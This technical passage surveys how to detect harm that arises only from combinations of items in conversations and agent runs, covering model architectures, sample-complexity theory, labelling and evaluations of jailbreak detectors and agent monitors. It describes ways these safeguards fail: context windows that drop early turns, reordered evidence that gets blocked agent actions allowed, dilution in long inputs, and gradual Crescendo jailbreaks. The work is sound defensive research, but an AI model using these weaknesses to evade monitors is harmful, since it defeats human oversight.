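The table shows how many operations each method needs for a conversation of 24 turns and for an agent's run of 400 actions.

| Method | Formula | 24 items | 400 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode each item once | n | 24 | 400 |
| Self-attention through 16 go-betweens | 2 × 16n | 768 | 12,800 |
| Self-attention between all items | n² | 576 | 160,000 |
| Score every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 276 | 79,800 |
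| Score every group of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 2,024 | 10,586,800 |
| Score every group of four | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | 10,626 | 1,050,739,900 |

The go-betweens, a shortcut from the *Set Transformer* paper, are a small number of learned vectors that collect information from all the items and pass it back. Computation then grows in proportion to n, which saves a lot for 400 items but nothing for 24. The last three rows count each selection once. If the scoring function treats "A, B" and "B, A" differently, as Janossy pooling allows, the counts are 2, 6 and 24 times as large.

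The operations also differ in how much compute they take. Each comparison in self-attention only multiplies two vectors, so 160,000 of them take little compute. Scoring the pairs with a language model takes far more, since 79,800 pairs mean 79,800 calls for one agent run. That would be practical only after a fast rule had narrowed the pairs down, for example to those in which one action reads confidential data and the other sends something out.

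### When order has to enter

Set functions, such as Deep Sets and the Set Transformer, give the same messages the same score in any order. Suppose Ben writes to Ana, "I'll be outside your office at six", and Ana replies, "Please don't contact me again." Ben has made an unwelcome suggestion and Ana has refused it. If Ana sends her message first and Ben replies with his, he is harassing her. Both models must get one of these conversations wrong, however much data they train on.

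The simplest fix is to attach a position to each item, like the times in a bag, so that the two conversations become different sets. For pair scoring, it is enough to score each pair once, with the earlier item first.

A recurrent network reads the items one after another and updates a fixed-length vector, its *state*, after each. The state could record whether Ana has asked Ben to stop, and the network would flag any message he sends after she has. This takes only one update per item and works while the conversation is still going on. But the state has to hold everything the network needs from earlier items.

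When the order of items doesn't matter, a sequence model has to learn to ignore it. A shopping basket of ten products, for example, can be listed in over 3.6 million orders that all mean the same thing. Zaheer and colleagues trained Deep Sets and two kinds of recurrent network to add up at most ten digits, then tested them on up to 100. Deep Sets did much better on the longer lists. It had an advantage on this test because its structure already includes a sum, but the result shows how much a model can gain when its structure matches the rule it has to learn.

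A *two-level encoder* processes the order of words within a turn separately from the order of turns in a conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes one that detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. A pretrained language encoder first reads each turn by itself and produces a summary vector of 768 numbers. The model adds one learned vector for the turn's position and another for the speaker (user or assistant). A second network then applies self-attention to the summaries and can also attend to individual words in any turn.

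This saves a lot of computation. Joining 24 turns of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) into one text gives 6,144 tokens and 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the network. Reading the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million comparisons. Comparing the summaries adds only a few hundred, and looking back at the words adds roughly 150,000. However, the model reads only the 24 most recent turns and at most 256 tokens of each. If a user sets up a scheme in turn 1 and completes it in turn 30, the detector's input at turn 30 no longer includes turn 1.

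### Language models that read the whole group

A long-context language model can process all the items as one text and give a verdict. It is technically a sequence model, because it applies self-attention to tokens and has information about their positions. Its main advantage comes from pretraining, which may have included text about, for example, how two medicines interact. A model trained only on labelled groups has to learn each dangerous combination from examples. A language model can also follow a policy written in plain language, so changing the policy doesn't require new labels.

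Reading items together can also make the share a model flags more accurate. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave small open models sentences from social media. When Llama-3-8B read the sentences in a hate-speech collection one at a time, it flagged 71% of them, although only 38% were hateful. The share it flagged came closer to the true share when it read many sentences in one prompt, but it still often flagged the wrong ones.

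The disadvantage is that the verdict can depend on features of the text unrelated to harm, such as the order of the evidence. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) tested six language models on deciding whether an agent may carry out a proposed action. Each model saw the same evidence for 98 proposals in a standard order and in eight to ten random orders. The most stable model, Qwen3.8-27B, changed its decision at least once for 17% of the proposals, and the three least stable did so for about 90%. Repeating the same order changed the decision for at most 4 of 97 proposals, so chance variation doesn't explain these results.

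With so many orders, a model has many chances to change its decision. But even two random orders led to different decisions in 7 to 47% of comparisons, against at most 2.8% for two identical presentations. Whenever Qwen3.8-27B changed its decision, it switched between allowing the action and blocking it, rather than between allowing it and asking a human. Depending on the model, 71 to 86% of the proposals that it didn't allow in the standard order were allowed in at least one random order, so anyone who can influence how the evidence is arranged has an opportunity to get a proposal allowed.

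Stronger models have the problem too. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original piece of machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. They often chose correctly when the two came in one order and wrongly when they came in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest effects. When it was right in only one order, its explanation identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, so it could recognise the flaw but didn't do so reliably. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), language models comparing two responses kept their verdict in only 65% of cases after the responses swapped places. The evidence for conversations is thinner. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered the turns of artificial dialogues, which changed 8.5 to 18.5% of two Gemini models' answers to questions about them. The paper treats this as a secondary result because its dialogue tests used different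 scoring methods.

Unrelated items nearby can also affect a verdict. *Judged in Company* (2026) describes a moderation system that sends a language model 16 video comments at a time and asks for a verdict on each. Grouping the comments by topic instead of by file order changed 6.7% and 8.7% of decisions in two comparisons, more than rewording the moderation rules did. A detector of joint harm should let one item affect the reading of another only when the two are related.

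Long inputs cause a different kind of error. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 safety classifiers built on language models. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When they filled the same length with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution and a smaller part from length itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) also found that length alone reduces performance, even when a model can retrieve everything relevant and nothing distracts it. In *LongGuard*'s 16,384-word prompts, recall was 31 points higher when the passage was at the beginning or end than when it was in between. The decline varied a lot between classifiers, and recall for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%.

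Each of these passages was harmful on its own. Joint harm is probably harder to find in a long text, because the model has to notice several passages and connect them. The remedy that worked best for Chen and colleagues was to cut the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, classify each chunk separately and flag the whole text if any chunk was harmful. On their main test, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 65 to 82 out of 100, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 17% to 29%. This method applies the maximum rule to chunks, so it would miss a harmful combination with one half in the first chunk and the other in the tenth, because no chunk contains both halves.

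Sensitivity to order has more promising remedies. *PEARL* (2025) trains a language model on the orderings it handles worst. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changes how a pretrained model encodes positions and which tokens attend to each other, so that reordering the items provably can't change the output, while the words inside each item keep their order. The modified model runs as fast as the original and performed about as well or better in the paper's tests. Set-LLM would suit a shopping basket or a gatekeeper's list of evidence, but not Ana and Ben's messages, because a model that ignores the order of messages can't tell whether Ben wrote before or after Ana asked him to stop.

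## How many labelled groups does a detector need?

A model that can represent the right rule must still learn it from examples, and confirmed cases of joint harm are scarce. The *sample complexity* of a learning problem is the number of labelled examples a learner needs. For group detectors, it depends mostly on whether the designer already knows how item labels combine or the detector must learn which combinations are harmful.

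### Sample complexity and VC dimension

*On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Auer, 1998) describes the standard framework, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The designer chooses ε, the highest acceptable error rate on new cases, and δ, the highest acceptable chance of missing that target because the training sample happened to be unrepresentative. A common method is to pick any rule from some class that gets every training example right. With enough examples, such a rule is probably accurate.

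The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class of detectors is. A class that can fit any labels will fit the training data even when the labels are random, so a good fit is no evidence that the rule is right. The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of examples on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no labels. For example, detectors that flag a message when its score exceeds a threshold have VC dimension 1. They can flag or pass any single message, but given two messages with scores 0.3 and 0.7, no threshold flags the first and passes the second. Linear classifiers on d numbers have VC dimension d + 1.

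*Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) restates the classical result that a learner can succeed with an infinite class of rules exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by ε, or by ε² if no rule in the class is perfect.

### When the designer knows the rule

Suppose an item classifier comes from a class with VC dimension d, every bag has at most r items, and a known rule turns the item labels into a bag label. Sabato and Tishby proved that the VC dimension of the resulting bag classifier, d_r, satisfies

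d_r ≤ max{16, 2d·log₂(2er)},

where e ≈ 2.718. The rule can be "at least one item is positive", "all items are positive", "an odd number are positive" or any other function of the labels.

The proof counts patterns. Suppose the bag classifier can produce every pattern of labels on some set of s bags, which makes 2ˢ patterns. These bags contain at most rs items. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label rs items in at most (ers/d)ᵈ ways. Because the rule is fixed, two different patterns of bag labels must come from two different patterns of item labels. So

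2ˢ ≤ (ers/d)ᵈ.

The left side doubles with every extra bag, while the right side grows only as a power of s, so s can't be large. *On Multiple-Instance Learning of Halfspaces* (Diochnos, Sloan and Turán, 2011) simplifies the inequality by writing x for s/d, which gives 2ˣ/x ≤ er. Solving this numerically gives a somewhat lower limit on s than the theorem's formula. The last column of the table applies the formula to a linear classifier on text vectors of 768 numbers, for which d is 769.

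| Largest bag | Theorem's formula | Inequality solved directly | Formula with d = 769 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 11.5d | 7.7d | about 8,900 |
| 1,000 items | 24.8d | 15.3d | about 19,100 |

Making the bags a hundred times larger only about doubles the limit. If the designer instead joined 1,000 message vectors into one vector of 768,000 numbers and trained a linear classifier on that, the VC dimension would be 768,001. The known rule keeps the limit much lower because the detector learns only one item classifier and applies it to every item.

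In general, the logarithm cannot be avoided. Sabato and Tishby constructed item classes for which the VC dimension of the bags is at least d times the rounded-down logarithm of r, for any rule in which each of r items can change the verdict. For linear item classifiers under the standard assumption, Diochnos and colleagues proved a lower limit that comes to 3,840 when each item is described by 768 numbers and each bag holds 1,000 items. The VC dimension in that case is therefore between 3,840 and about 11,800.

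These figures are worst cases over all possible data, so they are better for comparing problems than for predicting how many labels a project will need. Bounds for neural networks have similar limitations. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) derives bounds for two networks, one that transforms the items before taking the maximum and one that does so afterwards. It notes that the bounds don't establish which network generalises better, and uses an experiment to compare them. *PAIR-Former* (2026), a model that predicts which genes small RNA molecules regulate, selects at most K items from each bag and compares only those. The main term of its error bound is proportional to √(K/M), where M is the number of labelled bags, and doesn't depend on the bag's full size. Selecting four times as many items therefore takes about four times as many labelled bags to keep that term the same. But a selector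 that scores items separately could discard half of a harmful combination if that half looks harmless on its own.

### Where joint harm strains the theorem

The theorem assumes that the rule is known and that it uses one yes-or-no label per item. The second assumption fails even for a simple data leak. The agent from the earlier example can read customer records (A), email an outsider (B), read salaries (C) or post publicly (D). We now add a fifth action, E, which formats a table and is safe with any of the others.

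Suppose one label per action were enough. If A and B had different labels, E would share a label with one of them, and E paired with the other would have the same labels as the harmful pair A with B. So A and B must have the same label, and E must have the opposite one. The same argument applies to C and D, so all four have the same label, and no rule that ignores order can distinguish the safe pair A with C from the harmful pair A with B.

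Two labels per action, "reads confidential data" and "sends something out", solve the problem. The theorem covers a single item classifier, but its counting argument can be extended to k component detectors joined by a known rule. If each detector's class has VC dimension d, then together they can label rs items in at most (ers/d)ᵏᵈ ways. The inequality is the same as for one detector with dimension kd and bags of kr items, so the limit becomes

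max{16, 2kd·log₂(2ekr)}.

For three linear detectors on 768 numbers, one for each part of Willison's "lethal trifecta", the limit is about 33,900 for runs of 10 actions and 64,600 for runs of 1,000. These limits are three to four times the limit for one detector. Detecting a harmful combination from group labels therefore raises the limit only moderately if the designer can name the combination's parts.

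A designer who is slightly unsure about the rule also needs few extra labelled groups. If the rule could be any of 1,000 candidates, the right side of the inequality grows by a factor of 1,000, which adds little more than ten to the limit on s. The detector needs far more labelled groups when the designer can't name the parts at all and any combination of items might be the harmful one.

### Enough examples but no fast method

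The VC dimension determines how many examples contain enough information. It doesn't guarantee that a computer can extract that information in a reasonable time.

The best case is when the items in a bag are independent draws from the same source. *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai) reduces this case to ordinary learning with noisy labels. The learner takes one item from each bag and gives it the bag's label. Under the standard assumption, a positive item always gets the right label, because its bag is positive. A negative item gets the wrong label if another item in its bag is positive. Since the items are independent, this is equally likely for every negative item, and algorithms that tolerate one-sided noise can learn from these labels. If 1% of items are positive, about 9% of negative items get the wrong label in bags of 10, and 63% do in bags of 100.

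The efficient methods need more data than the counting argument implies. Blum and Kalai's faster method needs about d²r/ε² bags, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn a box in d dimensions, the kind of rule that Dietterich and colleagues used for musk molecules. The number of bags grows in proportion to r instead of its logarithm, and halving the error rate ε quadruples it.

The assumption that items are independent fits joint harm poorly. An agent emails a file because it has just read it, and a user who splits a task into several questions chooses each one to fit the others. Auer, Long and Srinivasan (2000) showed in *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* that learning is much harder when the items in a bag can depend on one another in any way. If an algorithm could learn boxes from such bags in time polynomial in the dimension, the bag size, 1/ε and 1/δ, then RP would equal NP, which means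 that fast randomised algorithms would exist for a huge family of puzzles and scheduling problems that researchers believe have none.

Letting the algorithm output something other than a box may not help. Sabato and Tishby point out that it would then be able to learn DNF formulas, which nobody could do efficiently for general data when they wrote. A DNF formula is a list of combinations joined by "or", such as "A and B, or C and D", so a list of forbidden combinations is a DNF formula.

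Diochnos and colleagues proved that even finding a linear item classifier that fits all the bag labels is NP-complete when bags have three or more items. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into bags. Each clue in the puzzle requires at least one of three things to be true, just as a positive bag of three items requires at least one item to be positive. Finding a classifier that fits the bags would therefore solve the puzzle.

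Hardness results like these concern worst-case data, and additional assumptions can avoid them. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, gave an efficient algorithm that doesn't require the items in a group to have identical distributions. It needs a smooth combining rule under which a higher item score never lowers the group's score. The item classifier must also be a smooth function or leave a clear gap between positive and negative items. When the rule averages the item scores, the number of labelled groups needed doesn't depend on their size. A rule under which an approval makes a large payment acceptable would need separate handling, because adding an approval makes the group safer.

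### Parity, the hardest kind of combination

Some rules, such as *parity* rules, can in principle be learned from few examples, but nobody knows an efficient way to learn them when a few labels are wrong. For example, suppose some of an agent's commands switch a shared folder between private and public, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The folder starts private, and a run is harmful if it leaves the folder public, which happens when the run contains an odd number of switches.

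If every label is right, each run gives one equation about which commands are switches, and ordinary algebra can find the switches from about as many runs as there are commands. This method fails when some labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2000), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a method that tolerates noise, but it runs only slightly faster than exponential time. Cryptographers rely on the noisy problem being hard, and Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call its hardness a "foundational assumption" of their field. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the same assumption to prove that a problem of learning from ambiguous sets is hard for a learner that can only request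 random samples.

Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, reviews how much data fast methods need when each example involves only k items. One simple method waits until the same k items turn up twice, then compares the two labels. The labels usually agree if they follow a parity rule, but agree only half the time if they are random. With 1,000 commands, runs of four commands and 1% wrong labels, this method needs about a million runs, ignoring constant factors, just to tell whether the labels follow any rule. Bangachev's improved method needs about 100,000. In principle, 2,000 are enough with unlimited computing time.

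When the parity involves only a few item types, a computer can try every possible subset of that size. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* gives the running time of this search as the number of ways to choose k types out of n. Choosing three out of 1,000 gives 166 million subsets, which is manageable, but choosing ten gives about 3 × 10²³.

Few real harms are likely to be pure parities. Parity is hard to learn because knowing only some of the items in a group doesn't help predict its label. If half the commands are switches, for example, knowing three of the four commands in a run doesn't make either label more likely. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post, presents a proof that gradient-based training, the usual way to train neural networks, can't learn such rules in polynomial time. A combination of three required items is easier to learn because each item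 occurs more often in harmful groups than in harmless ones, so each one alone is some evidence of harm.

### One unknown harmful triple

Now suppose there are 1,000 item types and a group is harmful if it contains one particular triple of them, which nobody knows. The number of candidate triples is

N = (1,000 × 999 × 998)/6 = 166,167,000.

A candidate whose error rate is above ε gets a random group right with probability less than 1 − ε. The chance that it gets m groups right is then less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N·e^(−εm). This is below δ when

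m ≥ (ln N + ln 1/δ)/ε.

Here ln N is 18.9, and for δ = 0.05, ln 1/δ is 3.0. Reaching an error rate of ε = 0.01 therefore takes about 2,200 random groups.

A 1% error rate is useless if the harm is rare, because a detector that never flags anything can achieve it. If the triple occurs in two of every million groups, that detector is wrong only twice in a million. To rule it out, the designer might set ε at one in a million, which raises the bound to about 22 million labelled groups, only about 44 of them harmful.

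*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) finds that rarity similarly increases the number of examples needed when the rule is known but the item labels are hidden. If only one assignment of item labels fits the rule and the data, the bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/κ, where κ is a lower limit on how often each possible sequence of item labels occurs. If the rarest sequence occurs once in a million examples, the bound includes a factor of a million.

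A learner that can choose its own groups needs far fewer labels. *On Multistage Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) describes a halving search. It starts with all 1,000 types, which must be harmful together, and tests half of them. If that half is still harmful, the search continues inside it. If not, the search keeps that half as a background and adds half of the remaining types. Finding one member of the triple takes about ten tests, so finding all three takes about 30. This could work where a machine gives the label, for example by running an agent in a sandbox with 500 tools enabled, but a human moderator can't sensibly judge a basket of 500 products.

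### Collecting more harmful examples

Most projects can't choose their groups so freely, but they can *enrich* the training data, which means including far more harmful groups than occur in real traffic. The triple example shows why this works so well. Suppose every group contains 20 different types. The first confirmed harmful group reduces the candidates from 166 million to 1,140, the number of triples in it. If the other 17 types in each harmful group are there by chance, a second harmful group leaves about one wrong candidate on average, and after a third, the chance that any wrong one survives is about 0.5%.

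Real groups are harder to learn from. If every harmful run also opens a browser, harmful runs alone can't show that the browser is irrelevant, however many there are. The learner also needs *hard negatives*, which are harmless groups that closely resemble harmful ones. An example is a run that opens a browser and contains two members of the triple but not the third.

Enrichment also changes what an error rate means. If half the training groups are harmful, the bound for ε = 0.01 is again about 2,200 groups, but a detector that meets this target could still flag 2% of harmless groups. In a million real groups, two of them harmful, that would be about 20,000 false alarms. Reducing false alarms takes many more harmless groups. These are easy to collect because nearly every group in ordinary traffic is harmless, though they will include a few harmful groups that haven't been labelled.

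The detector's scores also stop being accurate probabilities. A score is *calibrated* if, among groups with a score of 0.9, about 90% are harmful. When half the training data is harmful and only two in a million real groups are, the correction is to multiply the odds by the real base rate:

real odds ≈ p/(1 − p) × 2/1,000,000,

where p is the detector's score. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in training, but only about 18 chances in a million in real traffic. The correction requires a good estimate of the base rate, which is difficult for a rare harm. It also assumes that the harmful and harmless training groups are typical of their kinds. Adding hard negatives breaks this assumption on purpose, so a team that uses them needs a separate random sample of real traffic to recalibrate the scores.

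### The long tail of combinations

So far there has been only one harmful triple. In practice there may be thousands, most of them rare, and learning one reveals little about the others. *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs* (Pham and Ta, 2026) studies this problem for triples scattered at random among n types. A test returns yes if the group contains at least one harmful triple. The number of tests their method needs is proportional to m·log n, where m is the expected number of harmful triples, so twice as many triples take about twice as many tests. Combinations of different sizes can require far more tests. Pham and Ta cite a lower bound for this case that grows like (2m/r)^(r/2), where r is the size of the largest combination. For 1,000 combinations of up to six types, this is about 37 million tests, ignoring constant factors.

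Random examples miss many rare combinations. Suppose there are 10,000 harmful combinations and their frequencies follow a common pattern, in which the second most frequent occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. After 1,000 confirmed harmful groups, about 41% of new harmful groups would contain a combination the detector had never seen. After 10,000, about 18% still would. A detector that memorises combinations misses these cases, even if it catches every combination it has seen.

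Using the meanings that items share can greatly reduce the number of labelled groups a detector needs. Suppose the 1,000 types fall into 20 categories of 50, and a group is harmful if it contains one item from each of three particular categories. This single rule covers 50³ = 125,000 triples. The table compares different kinds of harm using the same formula as before, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

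| What the detector has to learn | Possible rules | Random groups needed |
|---|---|---|
| Which 3 of 20 known categories are harmful together | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| One harmful triple | 166 million | 2,200 |
| Three categories, without knowing which types belong to them | about 10⁶⁰² | 139,000 |
| 1,000 unrelated triples | about 10⁵⁶⁵³ | 1.3 million |
| 125,000 unrelated triples | about 10⁴⁴⁴⁷⁰⁰ | 102 million |

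The first and last rows can describe the same number of harmful triples, but the detector in the last row needs about 100,000 times as many groups because it has to learn each triple separately. *Concomitant Group Testing* (2023) reports the same advantage when the tester chooses which groups to test. Far fewer tests are needed when every harmful set consists of one item from each of several classes than when harmful sets can be arbitrary combinations.

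A pretrained text encoder can supply the categories. If it gives "reads the payroll" and "reads the salaries" similar vectors, a detector trained on leaks of salaries may also catch a leak of the payroll, even though no training example contained that action. This works only when items with similar vectors are also alike in what makes them harmful. Two medicines with similar names and uses can interact very differently with a third, and then the detector has to learn each dangerous combination separately or get it from a reference list.

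More detailed labels don't always solve the problem either. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) studies groups labelled with the share of positive items instead of a yes or no, and *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the theory to other measures of error. Such labels are useful when some items are harmful on their own. In joint harm, no single item is harmful, so the share is zero in every group and doesn't distinguish harmful groups from harmless ones.

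## Where do labels come from when confirmed cases are rare?

The estimates above assume that somebody can label each group correctly. A moderator can label a single message quickly, but has to read a whole group to label it. The test conversations of Hu and colleagues average about 1,960 tokens, and each takes roughly six minutes to read. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, moderators reading conversations at random would need about 100,000 hours to find 100 harmful ones.

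Reading a user's conversations doesn't always show whether they led to harm. A user who collects the parts of a plan from a chatbot may act on it months later or never, and the provider may not find out in either case. Outside researchers have even less information, because providers hold the users' histories and generally can't share them for privacy reasons. Most labels therefore come from substitutes for confirmed harm.

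### Generated examples, model judges, bans and reviewers

One substitute for confirmed cases is to start from a known harm and generate a group of items that conveys it. Lv and colleagues had language models expand seven risk categories into specific harmful scenes, split each scene into visual clues, and describe a separate harmless image for each clue. One of their examples shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The groups need no separate labelling because they are designed to be harmful. But this method covers only harms that a language model can generate. It also makes every image a clue, whereas a real post might mix three clues with ten holiday photographs. Lv and colleagues warn that their generated images may differ from real social media posts in style and intent.

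Language models can also act as judges. Lv and colleagues used three of them to label each set of images and accepted an automatic label only when all three labels matched. The labels differed so often that the team also had to recruit human annotators.

A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on its instructions. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with four differently worded prompts for spotting malicious instructions hidden in documents. The model's recall ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. With the most sensitive prompt, which gave it the role of a security analyst, the model also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. A team that labelled its data this way could conclude that harm is rare or common depending on the prompt.

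*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes platforms using language models at every stage, from creating training data to helping human reviewers. If similar models write the examples, label them and check the results, they may all miss the same kinds of harm without any test revealing it.

Platforms also have records of their own enforcement. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system on Facebook and Instagram that chooses how to respond to abusive accounts, for example by disabling them temporarily or texting them a code. The system logs the results of its actions and can retrain on them daily, using data on 8 million accounts for each platform. To estimate how often it acts wrongly, it counts the days on which an account files a bug report, since some users mistake a wrongful block for a bug. This measure misses innocent users who leave without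 complaining and counts abusers who complain.

Bans have two further problems as labels for joint harm. A ban applies to an account, so it doesn't identify which of the user's messages belong together. A detector trained only on past bans also learns to find only the kinds of abuse the platform could already detect.

Human review is slower but can directly check whether a set meets the definition of joint harm. For each of Lv and colleagues' image sets, two annotators judged every image alone and then the whole set. The team discussed disagreements and revised or removed any set that stayed ambiguous. This makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real moderation, where ambiguous cases can't be removed.

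Even when reviewers agree, a label may not indicate joint harm. Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as a jailbreak if any of the assistant's turns contains harmful content that the user obtained by manipulation. Such a conversation contains a hidden harmful item, the assistant's reply, even if every user message is harmless. Other datasets also label failed attempts as jailbreaks. Hu and colleagues' detector classifies a conversation without receiving the assistant's final turn. If the harm appears only in that turn, the label depends on text that the detector didn't have.

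### Learning from confirmed cases and unlabelled traffic

A provider with a few confirmed cases and a large amount of unlabelled traffic can use *positive-unlabelled learning*. Treating all unconfirmed traffic as harmless would mislabel the harmful groups that nobody has found, and this method corrects for those errors.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the standard correction. Let y = 1 mean that a group is harmful and s = 1 that somebody has confirmed it. Only harmful groups can have s = 1. Suppose that every harmful group has the same chance c of confirmation, whatever its features x. Then

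p(s = 1 | x) = p(y = 1 | x) · c,

and therefore

p(y = 1 | x) = p(s = 1 | x) / c.

The provider trains an ordinary classifier to separate confirmed groups from all the others, then divides the classifier's scores by c, the fraction of harmful groups that moderators confirm. If c is 20%, a score of 0.15 means a 75% chance of harm. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a provider that only wants to rank groups for review doesn't need to know c.

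To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over confirmed cases kept out of training. In an artificial example where the true value was 0.2, 20 such cases gave an estimate of 0.193. The estimate also yields the base rate. If moderators have confirmed 50 harmful conversations out of 100,000 and c is 0.2, about 250 are harmful in total, or 0.25%. This works only if the confirmed cases come from the same sample as the unlabelled ones, so a team that adds confirmed cases from elsewhere can no longer estimate the base rate this way.

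The formula assumes that confirmed cases are "selected completely at random" from all the harmful ones. Joint harm is likely to violate this assumption, because moderators who look at single items mostly confirm harms that show in a single item. Suppose they confirm half of the blatant cases but only 1% of the subtle combinations, and that a blatant group and a subtle group each have an 80% chance of being harmful. The classifier gives the blatant group a score of 0.4 and the subtle one 0.008. Dividing by an average c of 0.25 gives 1.6, which is impossible for a probability, and 0.032. The ranking is also wrong, since the two groups should score the same.

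*PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) gives a similar example from customer data, in which very active users are more likely to be labeled. The remedy is to replace c with a function e(x), the chance that a harmful group with features x gets confirmed. But the provider can't estimate e(x) for subtle combinations without knowing how many of them its moderators miss. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* calls biased labels a particularly challenging case, because existing methods either need such estimates or make overly restrictive assumptions about how labels arise.

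The estimate of c is accurate only under a second assumption, that every group with the same features as a confirmed case is harmful. The basket of chemicals on Amazon doesn't satisfy this, because hobbyists and bombers can buy the same things. If half of such baskets are harmful and c is 0.2, the classifier gives them a score of 0.1. Averaging the scores of the confirmed baskets then gives an estimate of 0.1 for c, so the corrected probability is 1 when it should be 0.5. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, call both assumptions "very strong".

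### The same detector on synthetic and real conversations

The choice of harmless examples can affect how good a detector looks, even to the point of deciding it, although such examples seem easy to collect. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests a jailbreak detector called GradSafe. GradSafe pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which training on that reply would change the model's parameters. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how similar its gradient is to the average gradient of known harmful prompts.

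GradSafe was designed for single prompts. To apply it to conversations, the study scored every stretch of three consecutive user turns and took the highest score. It also tried joining all the user turns into one text. The attacks were 537 multi-turn jailbreaks written by people. The study used two sets of harmless conversations, a synthetic set from Gemini 2.5 Pro on topics such as cooking and travel, and a real set from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. For each method, the study chose a threshold on the synthetic set and applied it unchanged to the real one.

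| Turns scored together | Harmless conversations | AUC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 8.7% |
| Three | 2,000 from WildChat | 0.76 | 90.9% |
| All | 183 synthetic | 0.98 | 15.3% |
| All | 2,000 from WildChat | 0.74 | 90.7% |

A provider that relied on the synthetic test would have blocked nine out of ten legitimate conversations. Choosing a new threshold on real data reduces the false alarms, but the detector still performs worse than it did on the synthetic test. With three-turn windows and a false-positive rate of 10% on WildChat, it catches only 40% of the attacks.

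The two sets differ in length as well as realism. Most of the synthetic conversations have just two turns, while the WildChat sample matches the attacks in length. A longer conversation has more windows, and so more chances of a high maximum score. The comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

Some of the WildChat conversations also contain jailbreak templates, which Sheta and colleagues kept because real traffic contains them too. These templates can't plausibly explain the whole drop in AUC from 0.98 to 0.76. If a share q of the "harmless" conversations were really attacks and scored like the other attacks, the AUC would be 0.98 − 0.48q, so q would have to be about 46% to account for the drop.

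The choice of attacks also matters. Scoring one turn at a time worked best on WildChat, with an AUC of 0.81, so many of these attacks probably contain a single revealing message. The dataset classes 146 of the 537 as direct requests. The study also tested 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. The AUC was 0.50 for single turns, no better than chance, and 0.31 for three-turn windows, which means the detector usually ranked these attacks below ordinary conversations. The detector reads only the user's turns, and the harmful content in these attacks typically appears in the assistant's replies.

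Another 51 Crescendo runs had crashed, leaving only the original harmful request as a single prompt. Counting these as attacks would have raised the single-turn AUC from 0.50 to 0.59, so Sheta and colleagues left them out of their main results. The detector also did poorly on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.59 on the human-written attacks.

### Labels on whole runs and labels on steps

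A monitor that has to stop an agent in time needs to score unfinished runs. The simplest way to train one is to give every step the label of the whole run. But a run that ends badly often begins with the same steps as one that ends well, so identical openings get opposite labels.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the same labelling problem for agents that carry out tasks on websites, though their concern was task failure, not harm. They define the *key step* as the first critical error that the agent doesn't later correct and that is associated with the final failure. They label the steps before it as on track, and the key step and every step after it as heading for failure.

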